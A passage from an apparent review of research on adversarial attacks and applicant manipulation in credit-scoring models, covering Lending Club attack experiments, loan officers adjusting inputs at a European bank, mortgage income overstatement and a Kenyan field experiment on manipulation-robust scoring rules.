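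An attack can seem much more effective when it is allowed to produce invalid data. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, built a testing tool called AURORA and tried it on a model that detects network intrusions. One attack changed 81.8% of the model's answers when it could alter the data freely, but it put numbers as high as 247,739 in columns that should contain only 0 or 1. When the researchers forced its output back into valid values, the rate fell to 42.9%. For another attack, it fell from 68.8% to 9.4%.

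Valid attacks can still be strong. A method designed for tables changed 89.2% of the answers while keeping to the rules. AURORA scores a model's robustness from 0 to 100 and discounts unrealistic attacks. It gave the model 13 against the strongest valid attacks but 73 against the strongest unconstrained ones, because it discounted almost all of the unconstrained attacks' successes. A lender that tested only with unsuitable attacks could therefore conclude that a fragile model was safe.

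Niewzwaag and colleagues measured how restricting which features can change affects attacks on credit data. With every feature free to change by 0.1, the AUC fell from about 0.90 to 0.78 under the one-step attack and 0.74 under the iterated one. When they allowed changes only to features they thought an applicant could alter, it fell to 0.86–0.87, a drop about a quarter as large.

The size of a budget also depends on how researchers scale the data, so a budget of 0.1 in one study can allow a change many times larger than a budget of 0.05 in another. Niewzwaag and colleagues rescale each feature so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. The highest income in their raw data is $8.7 million, so a budget of 0.1 would have allowed a change of about $870,000 if they had not removed implausible values first. If the highest remaining income were $250,000, the same budget would allow a change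 of $25,000, about a third of the average income. Baviskar's *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* uses a budget of 0.05 standard deviations, which would be about $3,100 for the same raw incomes.

### Results on Lending Club loans

Niewzwaag and colleagues ran the fullest attack experiment on credit models so far. They used 396,030 Lending Club loans to train a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer, a newer type of neural network, which was adapted to tables. Their attacker could change income, debt-to-income ratio, credit card balance, the share of card limits in use, loan purpose and zip code. They tried the three gradient attacks and salt-and-pepper noise, which pushes randomly chosen values to their minimum or maximum and swaps some categories.

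| Model | Clean AUC | One-step attack | Iterated attack | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.870 | 0.861 |
| Neural network | 0.901 | 0.873 | 0.872 | 0.878 | 0.855 |
| Transformer | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |

The drops range from 0.02 to 0.05, and the more flexible models are no more fragile than logistic regression. Surprisingly, random noise does about as much harm as a deliberate attack; a possible reason appears below.

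AUC doesn't measure everything a lender would care about. DeepFool leaves logistic regression with a higher AUC than the one-step attack does, yet it gets more defaulters approved. The model flags 76% of defaulters before any attack, 65% after the one-step attack and 56% after DeepFool. This happens because DeepFool moves defaulters just far enough to cross the cut-off, which changes the decision but hardly changes the ranking that AUC measures.

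The experiment lets the attack change more features than an applicant could easily misstate. Card balances and the use of card limits, for example, normally come from a credit bureau. But the attack may be too mild in another respect, because it leaves the loan's interest rate and Lending Club's own grade unchanged. The models use both, and the platform sets them after assessing the applicant, so a false income could improve them too.

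Stronger attacks on similar data do far more damage. TabularBench is a benchmark that supplies datasets, models and rules for valid changes. Its credit dataset has 28 features and nine rules relating them. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* reports testing nine models on this data with an attack that first uses gradients, with a penalty for breaking the rules, and then runs an evolutionary search for changes the gradients missed. Before the attack, the models correctly identified 60% to 70% of the loans in the smaller class, which appears to be the loans that went bad. After the attack, they identified between 0% and 53%. XGBoost's rate fell from 68% to 10%.

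The attacker didn't need access to the model under attack. When the researchers built the attack against a different model and then used it on XGBoost, the result was again 10%. But the models shared the same features and training data, and an outsider attacking a lender's private model would know less.

### The attack knows who will default

Both gradient formulas contain y, the borrower's actual outcome, which hasn't happened yet when an attacker applies for a loan. Some fraudsters know they won't repay, but someone who later defaults because they lose their job doesn't know this when they apply. People who will repay also have a reason to improve their applications.

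Niewzwaag and colleagues aim their gradient attacks at the "fully paid" category, and their results show that only the loans that defaulted changed. Under all three attacks, logistic regression correctly classifies 83.9% of repaid loans, the same as before. In a test set of about 62,600 loans, the one-step attack makes the model flag 1,335 fewer loans as likely defaults and miss about 1,330 more real defaulters, so these defaulters account for the whole drop. Salt-and-pepper noise is applied regardless of outcome, and it makes the model worse at classifying both groups.

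The fall in AUC depends largely on who attacks. In a logistic regression, making the same change to everyone's features lowers everyone's log-odds equally, as long as nobody is already at the end of a feature's range. The ranking of borrowers, and therefore the AUC, stays the same.

| Who changes their features | AUC of the logistic regression |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.904 |
| Every defaulter and nobody else | 0.862 |
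| One defaulter in ten, chosen at random | 0.900 |
| Everyone, by the same amount | 0.904 |

The first two rows are results from the study, and the others follow from them. The AUC is an average over defaulters, so if a tenth of them attack, it falls by a tenth as much as if they all did. If everyone attacks, the AUC doesn't change, but every PD is too low and the lender sets aside too little money. An experiment that reported only the AUC would miss this failure, which may be the more realistic one.

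When every feature could move by up to 0.4, the AUC fell to 0.07, meaning the model ranked a random defaulter as safer than a random non-defaulter 93% of the time. Applicants probably could not produce that result without knowing who would default.

Baviskar's attack in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* uses the outcome to lower the predicted default probabilities of defaulters and raise those of people who repay. With a budget of 0.05, a neural network's AUC fell from 0.735 to 0.658, and taking ten steps instead of one lowered it by only another 0.001. The AUC fell to about 0.71 with a budget of 0.01 and to about 0.56 with a budget of 0.10. The average calibration error rose from 4.5 to 8.1 percentage points.

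Baviskar also reports that the portfolio's expected loss rises 5%, from 15,071 to 15,841. The loans and their outcomes are the same, so the lender hasn't lost any more money. Expected loss rises because most borrowers repay, and the attack raises the model's PDs for those borrowers. For example, suppose everyone has a PD of 20%, and the attack shifts each PD five points in the wrong direction. The PD rises to 25% for the 80% who repay and falls to 15% for the 20% who default, so the average becomes 23%. Applicants who changed their features in their own interest would try to look safer, so the predicted loss would fall while the actual loss stayed the same.

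### Training on attacked loans

The usual defence is adversarial training. Niewzwaag and colleagues retrained each model on a mixture of 80% clean and 20% attacked loans. These are the results for the one-step attack:

| Model | Original, clean loans | Original, attacked loans | Retrained, clean loans | Retrained, attacked loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.898 | 0.947 |
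| Neural network | 0.901 | 0.873 | 0.897 | 0.952 |
| Transformer | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.901 | 0.980 |

The retrained models rank attacked loans much better than untouched ones. False information shouldn't make it easier to predict who will default, so a defence might be expected to bring the AUC back to about 0.90 at most.

The attack alters only defaulters' features, and always by a fixed amount, so a model can learn to treat the alteration as a sign of default. If every future defaulter added exactly $137 to their income, for example, a model trained on such applications would soon learn to associate incomes ending in 137 with default. It would perform well until defaulters added a different amount, such as $138. Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge that the models learn to recognise the fixed change, but they still count the high scores as robustness. A lender couldn't expect the same benefit,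 because real applicants don't know whether they will default.

The logistic regression results also suggest that the attack was out of date, probably because the researchers reused one they had built against the original model. An attack built against a logistic regression can't raise that model's AUC if it changes only defaulters' data, and only to lower their PDs. Yet the retrained model flags 87% of the attacked defaulters and only 71% of the same people on clean data, so the attack must have raised their PDs. This result illustrates why Dyrmishi and colleagues recommend testing a defended model with attacks that take the defence into account.

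The retrained logistic regression therefore also penalises the combination of changes that the original rewarded. If the original gave better scores for higher income and lower card use, honest applicants with both could now look riskier because of them.

The advantage is much smaller when the attack doesn't leave such a regular trace. DeepFool moves each borrower by a different amount, and models trained on it score between 0.901 and 0.907 against it, about the same as on clean loans. Training on the one-step attack gives no protection against salt-and-pepper noise. Training on a mixture of attacks gives more even results, but the scores of 0.91 to 0.98 against the gradient attacks are also higher than those on clean loans, so the same leak probably inflates them.

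Niewzwaag and colleagues repeated the experiment on loans from Prosper, another American online lender. The neural network's AUC was 0.698 on clean loans and 0.588 under the one-step attack. After training on that attack, it reached 0.811, far above its score on clean loans. The other two models gained little beyond their clean scores, so the leak doesn't help every model equally.

Baviskar's experiment gives a more believable picture of adversarial training as a defence. It generates new attacks against the current version of the model at every training step. Training raised the clean AUC from 0.735 to 0.743 and the attacked AUC from 0.658 to 0.666, so the attack lowered AUC by 0.077 both before and after. The defence slightly improved the ranking but didn't make it more resistant to the attack. It did reduce calibration error under attack, from 8.1 to about 3 points.

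A defence can also look effective because of how it is measured. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* reports that an adversarially trained model identified 81.5% of attacked loans in the smaller class, while the ordinary version identified only 66% of clean loans in that class. Because the measure covers only that class, a model could score 100% by rejecting everybody if the class contains the bad loans. A fair test would attack a random share of all loans, regardless of outcome, build the attack against the retrained model, and count the good borrowers that model rejects.

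### Why the clean AUC is so high

An AUC of 0.90 is unusually high for Lending Club loans. The models in the previous section reached between 0.61 and 0.73 on later loans. Random splits are easier than later loans, but Shoeibi and colleagues' logistic regression had an AUC of only 0.637 on loans from its own training year. Niewzwaag and colleagues got about 0.70 on Prosper loans with the same methods. Lending Club's interest rate and grade don't explain the gap, since the Prosper data include Prosper's own ratings.

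The data that Niewzwaag and colleagues used may leak loan outcomes through the zip code. Lending Club's original data give only the first three digits, according to the blog post *ai driven investing with lending club* (2017), and a record on Hugging Face shows a code in the form "341xx". Niewzwaag and colleagues may not have used the original file. Theirs has 396,030 loans, exactly as many as the practice file used in *Predicting Loan Repayment* (2024). Jovian's *Keras API Project Exercise*, which appears to use that practice file too, describes it as "a special version" that students can't replace with the original. If someone added full zip codes to it in a way that depended on whether borrowers repaid, a model could predict the outcome from the address.

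The results for salt-and-pepper noise fit this explanation. The noise swaps some zip codes for others and lowers the AUC of logistic regression by 0.043 on Lending Club loans, but by only 0.002 on Prosper loans, where the state takes the place of the zip code. This isn't proof, because the datasets differ in other ways, but a table of default rates by zip code would settle the question.

A leak would also affect the attack results. The gradient attacks appear not to change the zip code, so a model that relied heavily on it would lose little accuracy when income changed. This could be why the one-step attack lowers the neural network's score by 0.03 on Lending Club loans but by 0.11 on Prosper loans. A lender's model without such a feature might be considerably more fragile than the main results suggest.

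### What the experiments leave out

These experiments measure adversarial instability, not how often applicants manipulate their inputs. They assume an attacker who can change features without expense or risk of being caught, and who makes the largest change allowed whenever that helps. If only one defaulter in ten attacked, the AUC would fall by 0.004, less than the drop of about 0.01 in Nykredit's models over time. To estimate the real loss, a lender would need to know what share of applicants misreport and whether they are more likely than others to default. Records of real misreporting are a better source for both than these experiments.

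The experiments also don't account for checks on the applicant. Lending Club recorded whether it had verified each borrower's income, and Niewzwaag and colleagues give their models this information, but the attack can raise a verified income as easily as an unverified one. Restricting the attack to unverified incomes would be a simple improvement and would show how much protection verification provides. Some incomes in the "clean" data may also already be false, in which case the clean AUC doesn't measure how well the model performs on honest inputs.

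Baviskar splits the loans at random. Niewzwaag and colleagues do the same and also remove the date of each loan. Their results therefore don't show how the models would perform in another period, or whether the same attack would do more damage in bad times. Finding out would require running the attacks on loans from calm and turbulent periods, as in the study that divided loans by market volatility.

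## Manipulation found in lending records

A lender's records can sometimes reveal how often people manipulate loan applications. The most detailed records come from a large European bank that stored every version of each application, including versions its loan officers generally didn't know it had kept. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied the 242,011 consumer loan applications in these records, which run from May 2008 to June 2010.

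### Loan officers who tried again

The bank based its decisions on hard information, meaning facts a person can write down and check, such as income and debts. A loan officer typed these into the bank's system, which returned a rating from 1 (safest) to 24 (riskiest). If the rating was worse than a cut-off, the system refused the loan and the officer couldn't overrule it. But the officer could change the inputs and ask for a new rating. Berg and colleagues call each request for a rating a scoring trial, and counted 442,255 trials, an average of 1.83 per application.

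Officers had a good reason to try again. They earned a fee for each loan, and their bonus, which could reach 25% of their salary, didn't depend on whether borrowers repaid. The fee for a successful application was about 20 times the extra fee for improving a rating by one notch. The bank checked the paperwork for only a random sample of loans, and only after making them.

In one application from 4 May 2009, the officer entered debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The rating was 12 and the cut-off was 11, so the system refused the loan. Raising the income to €1,950 made no difference, but cutting the debts to €10,000 improved the rating to 11. The officer then tried debts of €19,000, which brought the rating back to 12. Thirteen minutes after the first entry, the officer had returned the debts to €10,000 and made the loan.

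To find out whether such cases were typical, Berg and colleagues used a regression discontinuity, a method that compares cases on either side of a cut-off. An applicant with a rating of 12 is only a little riskier than one with an 11, so if officers were simply correcting mistakes, the number of trials should change gradually from one rating to the next. Berg and colleagues fitted a curve to the ratings on each side and measured the gap between the curves at the cut-off:

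jump = log(expected trials just beyond the cut-off) − log(expected trials just inside it)

The jump was between 0.25 and 0.36, depending on the period and the type of curve, or about 29% to 43% more trials for applications that had just failed. Because the ratings are whole numbers, applications that just failed are a full notch away from those that just passed, so part of the gap could in principle reflect a real difference between applicants.

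A change in the bank's rules provides a better test. On 1 January 2009 the bank moved the cut-off from 14 to 11 because it was worried about the economy, but it did not change the officers' sales targets.

| First rating | Average trials with cut-off at 14 | Average trials with cut-off at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |

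When the cut-off moved, the jump in trials moved with it. Officers made many more trials for applicants with a first rating of 12, who now failed, and fewer for those with a 15, who were now harder to get past the cut-off. A recession wouldn't have produced this pattern, though it might have made officers more careful with every risky applicant.

### Extra trials and default

Some extra trials must have been honest, since even applications that passed at once had more than one on average. If officers were only correcting errors, though, borrowers with the same final rating should have defaulted equally often, however many trials it took to get there. Berg and colleagues compared default rates over the first 12 months of each loan:

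| Final rating | Cut-off at the time | Default rate, one or two trials | Default rate, more than two trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 14 | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| 14 | 14 | 7.1% | 12.1% |
| 9 | 11 | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| 11 | 11 | 7.8% | 10.1% |

Loans with extra trials had clearly higher default rates only at the cut-off itself, in the second and fourth rows. The differences in the other two rows are small enough to be due to chance. Across all ratings, with controls for the borrower, the loan and the officer, going from 1 trial to 2.63 (an increase of one standard deviation) raised the default rate by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, or 12% to 16% of the average rate of 2.5%.

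Two further results suggest that officers were manipulating the figures rather than correcting them. An applicant's first rating predicted default, but the improvement from the first rating to the last did not, so the new figures added no useful information. Default was also more common when officers made their trials in quick succession, and when they had lowered the figures for an applicant's debts or living costs. Officers can easily understate debts and costs by leaving something out, but they need a document to add income.

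Selective error correction could explain part of the effect. If officers looked for mistakes only in applications that had failed, they would correct the errors that hurt applicants and leave the ones that helped them. Borrowers approved this way would default more often than their ratings implied, even though no officer had entered a false figure. This explanation doesn't fit the 4 May application, where the officer replaced a figure and later restored it, but the default rates alone don't rule it out.

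The published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), adds that manipulation was widespread among officers and that those with poor sales did more of it towards the end of the year. It estimates that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

### Clustering at a threshold

Most lenders keep only the final version of an application, but manipulation can still be detectable if many applicants aim for the same number. If applicants reported their savings truthfully, about as many would report slightly less than a round number such as $100,000 as slightly more. *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance* (Garmaise, 2015) found that significantly more American mortgage applicants reported assets just above such numbers than just below them.

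Applicants who reported assets just above a threshold were almost 25 percentage points more likely to fall behind on their payments, in a sample where 20% of borrowers did so. When the lender hadn't verified the assets, the difference was more than 40 points. Some of these applicants had probably just rounded up an honest figure, which should have reduced the difference unless people who round their figures are also worse at repaying. Garmaise also found that adding threshold effects to a risk model helped it identify delinquent loans but also made it misclassify some safe ones.

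Researchers can estimate the number of manipulated reports from the size of a cluster. They fit a smooth curve to the number of people at each value and compare it with the actual number near the threshold. If the curve predicts 1,000 people in the band next to the threshold and there are 1,086, the excess of 86 is 7.9% of the people in the band. *Debtor income manipulation in consumer credit contracts* (Mikhed, Raina and colleagues, 2024) estimated the same share, 7.9%, for repayment plans that insolvent Canadians offered their creditors.

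These debtors had a reason to look poorer, because their required repayments depended on their surplus income, which is roughly income minus permitted expenses. After a reform in 2009, someone who reported a surplus of $200 a month had to pay $1,200 more over the life of the plan than someone who reported $199. Reported surpluses clustered just below $200, and debtors who manipulated their figures were less likely than others to default on their plans, perhaps because they had hidden income to fall back on. Mikhed and colleagues estimate that creditors lost 12% to 36% of their repayment on each manipulated filing. A lender that looked for manipulation only where defaults were unexpectedly high would miss a case like this.

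Defaults can also jump at a threshold without manipulation. Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, studied 76,372 mortgage applications at a European bank where a risk manager had to approve the riskier ones, which at first were those for more than 100% of the property's value. Among borrowers rated 3 or 4, the two-year default rate was 5.3% for those who borrowed less than 100% and only 1.8% for those who borrowed more.

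Berg attributes the difference in default rates mainly to the reviews, which cut defaults by more than half. Someone who saw only the final records might instead conclude that officers had understated loan-to-value ratios to stay under the limit. Some officers did change inputs to avoid a review, but Berg got similar results from the original figures. Clustering and default rates together are therefore better evidence of manipulation than either alone, and a record of the first inputs is better still.

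### Overstated income on mortgages

Incomes are harder to study than round-number assets because applicants needn't all aim for the same figure. *Liar's Loan?* (Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil, 2014) compares two groups of borrowers at a large American mortgage bank that made 721,767 loans between January 2004 and February 2008. One group had to document their finances in full. The other took low-documentation loans, which made up about 70% of the total and for which the bank asked for less proof or none.

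Using 138,515 fully documented loans, Jiang and colleagues estimated how income depended on a borrower's credit score, age, sex and ethnicity, on local incomes and unemployment, and on the year. They then predicted an income for each low-documentation borrower and subtracted it from the stated one. This measures overstatement if

average true income given x, low documentation ≤ average true income given x, full documentation

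where x stands for the features in the prediction. The assumption is plausible for employees, because those with high incomes usually benefit from proving them. It is less plausible for the self-employed, who often can't document a high income, so Jiang and colleagues left them out.

On average, low-documentation borrowers stated an income 28.7% above the predicted one, a gap of $1,830 a month. The median gap was 20.0%, or $753 a month. These figures are reasonable estimates for the group but weak evidence about any individual. The features explained only 6.9% of the variation in documented incomes, so many honest people would also earn far more than their predicted income.

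Among low-documentation borrowers, those who stated higher incomes were more likely to fall behind, the reverse of the pattern among fully documented borrowers. Jiang and colleagues split stated income into a predicted part and the excess over it. The predicted part lowered the risk of delinquency as usual. For loans that came through independent brokers, a one-standard-deviation increase in the excess raised the risk by 1.4 percentage points, or by 4.0 points including the effect of the larger loans that a higher stated income made possible. As a check, they repeated the first calculation on fully documented loans and found that an excess over predicted income slightly lowered the risk.

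This is strong evidence that reported income meant something different on unverified applications than on verified ones, but it doesn't quite prove that applicants lied. Employees who live on commissions or irregular overtime might prefer a loan with little paperwork, report a high income honestly and default more often, much like the contractors in the income example. Leaving out the self-employed removes many people with irregular incomes, but probably not all.

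Checking stated incomes against tax records avoids the problem, because an honest contractor who had declared all their pay would pass. National Mortgage News reports that one unnamed lender did this for 100 of its stated-income loans. In 90 cases the borrower had exaggerated their income by at least 5%, and in almost 60 by more than 50%. The sample is small, the lender may not have been typical, and some people earn money that they don't report for tax.

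### Worse borrowers with accurate records

Incentives can also ruin a model even when every field in the loan data is accurate. From the late 1990s, American lenders sold a growing share of their subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit records) to investors, a practice called securitisation. The share of new subprime loans securitised rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006, according to *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009).

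Investors could see a borrower's credit score and loan-to-value ratio, but not what a loan officer might learn in an interview, such as whether the applicant was likely to lose their job. Rajan and colleagues call this soft information. It takes time to collect, and a lender has little reason to collect it if the loan will be sold at a price based only on the recorded facts.

Suppose that 100 applicants have the same credit score and the same loan-to-value ratio. Eighty have a 5% probability of default, and the other 20 are about to lose their jobs and have a 30% probability of default. A lender that keeps its loans interviews everyone, refuses the 20 and has a default rate of 5%. A lender that sells its loans skips the interviews and lends to all 100, of whom 10% default. The recorded features are accurate and identical in both cases, but borrowers with those features are twice as likely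 to default when the lender sells its loans.

This is a relationship shift rather than input manipulation, because nobody has altered what the model reads. Like manipulation, though, it comes from people responding to incentives and would change again if the incentives did. It therefore falls between the two kinds of failure that lenders test for. A stress test with higher unemployment wouldn't reproduce it, and a check of the recorded fields would find nothing wrong.

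Rajan and colleagues tested the idea by fitting a logistic regression to loans from 1997 to 2000 and using it to predict defaults within two years on later loans. The model predicted that about 6% of loans from 2004 would default, but 13.9% did. Its prediction for loans from 2006 was 25.5 percentage points too low. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios, where soft information should matter most. From 2003 onwards, they were also larger for low-documentation loans. The same method had an average error close to zero on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, when securitisation was still fairly low.

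Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios also came to explain more of the variation in interest rates, from about 3% in 1997 to almost 50% in 2006, as one would expect if lenders had stopped using other information. In the published version, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) describe the episode as an instance of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that relationships estimated from past data can stop holding when people's incentives change.

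Falling house prices explain part of the failure, though prices rose in the two years after the 2004 loans. For 2006 loans, refitting the model with all earlier years reduced the error to 15.1 points. Adding the change in house prices over the next two years, which no lender could have known, reduced it further to 6.1 points.

False inputs may explain another part. Rajan and colleagues considered whether borrowers had temporarily inflated their credit scores, in which case the scores should have dropped soon after the loan. Such drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, but the model's errors were concentrated among those with low scores. Other fields were less reliable. *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries* (2013) compares what investors were told about mortgages with the loans' actual characteristics, and concludes that investors received some false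 information about second mortgages and whether borrowers lived in the property. An undisclosed second mortgage makes a borrower's stake in the house look larger than it is. The subprime failure therefore probably resulted from a mixture of missing soft information, false inputs and an economic downturn, and the size of the model's errors doesn't show how much each contributed.

Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, question how much securitisation contributed to these failures. They trained logistic regressions and machine learning models on American mortgages made between 2004 and 2016, and found that both could be very inaccurate on loans from other years, even after 2008, when the private securitisation that Rajan and colleagues had studied almost disappeared. Kiefer and Mayock attribute the failures to changes in how well the facts on an application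 predict later events that lead people to default, such as a fall in house prices.

Their results show that a model can fail in this way without a boom in private securitisation. They don't show that the boom was harmless, and they don't explain why the earlier errors were larger for low-documentation loans. Lenders also kept selling mortgages to government-backed buyers after 2008, so some lenders may still have had little reason to collect soft information.

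### Comparison with attack budgets

Real manipulators seem to change fewer inputs than an attack algorithm does, but by larger amounts. The average income overstatement that Jiang and colleagues estimated comes to about $22,000 a year, and the median to about $9,000. The attack budget of 0.05 standard deviations in the previous section allowed a change of about $3,100. The budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 could have allowed about $25,000, which is closer to that average, but it also let the attack change several other features. The officer in the 13-minute example cut the applicant's debts by 57% and raised the income by less than 3%.

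The effect on the score may still be similar. Among applications that failed their first trial at the European bank, the part of the score based on income, costs, assets and debts improved by an average of 0.19 between the first and last trials. The bank added this part directly to the log-odds, so the log-odds of default fell by the same amount. The worst-case attack on the five-feature scorecard in the first section lowered the log-odds by 0.2. The bank's average includes applications that officers left alone, so the average change among those they altered must have been larger. About 16% of the applications that failed at first had passed by the last trial.

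The gradient attacks on Lending Club loans altered only the features of future defaulters, which was their least realistic aspect. At the European bank, by contrast, only 12.1% of the borrowers who narrowly passed the original cut-off after more than two trials defaulted in the first year. Manipulation therefore probably damaged the bank's ranking of borrowers less than those experiments imply.

The direction of manipulation also depends on the incentive. An attack that only makes borrowers look safer would leave out the Canadian debtors, who gained by looking poorer.

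### Manipulation that leaves no trace

These methods work best when applicants are aiming for a known figure or when someone has kept an earlier version of the data. If a lender sets interest rates by the exact probability of default, each extra dollar of stated income lowers the rate slightly, so applicants have no single figure to aim for and their stated incomes don't cluster. An applicant who needs an income of $50,000 to qualify but claims $65,000 also won't appear in a cluster just above the cutoff.

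Skilled manipulators are hard to find even in the European bank's records. An officer who knew the rating system well could enter a false figure on the first attempt, and Berg and colleagues would have counted that as a single trial. They found no cluster of first ratings on the safe side of the cut-off, but their estimate was imprecise enough to miss an excess of around 20%. Loans from officers who had used the scoring system more in the previous three months also defaulted more often. Berg and colleagues suggest that practice had taught these officers to get the result they wanted in fewer trials.

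Statistical estimates of false reporting are less precise for features that have little effect on repayment. The method in *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* divides by the feature's effect on the outcome, so a small effect magnifies any error. In the income example, the original effect was 8 percentage points. If the lender knew that effect exactly and had measured the new one with a standard error of 0.4 points, the estimated share of false reports would have a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the original effect were only 2 points, that standard error would be 20 points.

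Lending records are most informative when the incentive changed and little else did, as when the European bank moved its cut-off. Such changes are rare, and lenders usually make them for reasons related to the economy, as this bank did. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the incentive themselves for a randomly chosen group.

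## Field experiments that change the incentive to manipulate

In a randomised experiment, researchers reward an input for a randomly chosen group of people and not for others during the same weeks. Both groups face the same economy, so the reward must have caused any difference between them that is larger than chance can explain.

Random assignment would distinguish the two cases in the income example, which otherwise look identical. Suppose the lender picks half of its 10,000 applicants at random and promises them, truthfully, that their stated income won't affect their interest rate. If the additional high incomes are lies told to get a lower rate, 62.5% of the other applicants will report a high income but only 50% of this group will. If they come from honest contractors, 62.5% of both groups will. The standard error of the difference is about 1 percentage point, so the lender would have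 a clear answer as soon as the applications arrived.

A reward can lead people to really improve as well as to manipulate, so researchers also need to know people's true circumstances to tell the two apart.

### A phone app in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) describe an experiment that met both conditions. They modelled it on digital credit, in which lenders score applicants by how they use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan at the time, and borrowers had already begun to exploit the scores. In one case the paper cites, a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rules and took $30,000 in a day.

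The researchers built an app that recorded over 1,000 measures of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts, and gave it to 1,557 adults in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they paid people cash. Each week the app presented a "challenge", a randomly assigned rule that determined the payment. Participants had to opt in before they saw their rule, so the rule couldn't influence who opted in. They could still drop out by not uploading their data.

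In control weeks, the payment didn't depend on phone use. In other early weeks, it depended on one behaviour, with offers such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. In the last stage, the app paid people for resembling a certain type of person, offering, for example, up to 1,000 shillings "if the app guesses you are a high-income earner".

The researchers had asked participants about their incomes when they joined, so they knew what the correct payment would have been for someone who made extra calls to look rich without being any richer. The phone records were accurate, but the extra calls were still manipulation, like renting a credit history.

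### How much manipulation costs

To predict how people will respond to a rule, Björkegren and colleagues estimate how hard each behaviour is to change. Let x₀ be the number of texts a person would naturally send in a week, β the reward per text and c the difficulty of changing that number. The person chooses the number of texts x that maximises

βx − ½c(x − x₀)²

The first term is the payment and the second is the burden of behaving unnaturally, which grows faster the further x moves from x₀. The person's best choice is x = x₀ + β/c. The estimate of c for texts is 0.035, so a reward of one cent per text leads a typical person to send 1/0.035 ≈ 29 extra texts. They earn 29 cents more and bear a burden worth about 14 cents.

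| Behaviour | Estimated c | Extra actions for a reward of one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Sending or receiving a text in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Receiving texts from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

The estimates come from comparing the same people in rewarded and control weeks. Rewards were assigned at random, so high rewards couldn't systematically coincide with busy weeks or public holidays. The individual estimates are still imprecise. For example, a simple regression estimates that a one-cent reward led to 24.5 extra texts, with a standard error of 16. But taken together, the rewarded behaviours clearly increased (p < 0.001). The responses were roughly proportional to the reward, as the formula implies, but people reacted less to penalties.

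These responses may be larger than an ordinary applicant's. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) explain that they held focus groups to find the best ways to change each behaviour and discussed such methods with participants when they joined. They wanted to imitate what borrowers would learn in the long run.

People also differed in their ability to manipulate, and someone at the 90th percentile found it about twice as easy as someone at the 10th. These differences cause most of the harm. If everyone sent 29 extra texts, the researchers could subtract the same amount from every score and the ranking would stay the same, as it did when every borrower made the same change to a logistic regression's inputs. But if some people send 40 extra texts and others send 20, the differences in their scores partly reflect skill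 at manipulation rather than income.

### A rule that allows for manipulation

An ordinary linear rule pays α + βx, with α and β chosen to minimise the average of

(y − α − βx₀)²

where y is the correct payment and x₀ is the behaviour seen before anyone had a reason to change it. The strategy-robust rule minimises the average of

(y − α − β(x₀ + β/cᵢ))²

where cᵢ is the difficulty for person i. The weight β now appears twice because a larger weight also causes more manipulation. The researchers know only the distribution of cᵢ among participants, so they average over many random draws from it.

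Suppose, for example, that the correct payment equals x₀, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Half of the people can't change their behaviour, and the other half have a c of 0.5, regardless of x₀. An ordinary rule learns a weight of 1. The second half then raise x by 1/0.5 = 2 and receive 2 too much, so the average squared error is 2. Lowering everyone's payment by 1 cuts the error to 1, since half now get 1 too much and half get 1 too little. The strategy-robust rule has a weight of about 0.59 and lowers payments by about 0.35, for an error of 0.29. Of that error, 0.17 comes from giving x too little weight and would remain even if nobody manipulated.

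In the experiment, the ordinary rule came from LASSO, a form of linear regression that drops weak features. Both rules used at most three behaviours so that participants could understand them. For income, the LASSO rule added 0.63 cents per call made, subtracted 0.40 cents per text sent and added 0.07 cents per text received. The strategy-robust rule added slightly less per call (0.54 cents), cut the penalty per text sent to 0.11 cents and replaced texts received with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to manipulate.

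### Results with and without disclosure

The experiment also randomized whether participants saw the rule. Some learned only which type of person the app was meant to identify. Others saw the exact formula and a calculator that showed what different behaviour would earn. The table gives the typical gap between the actual and the correct payment (the root mean squared error), averaged over all the characteristics the rules were meant to predict.

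| Condition | Ordinary rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, no reward for behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Rule kept secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%. After disclosure, the strategy-robust rule's error was 11% lower than the ordinary rule's (p = 0.021). Björkegren and colleagues report that disclosing the strategy-robust rule increased error by 9.3%, using the ordinary rule's error when secret as the baseline. The increase is 11% when compared with the strategy-robust rule's own error when secret.

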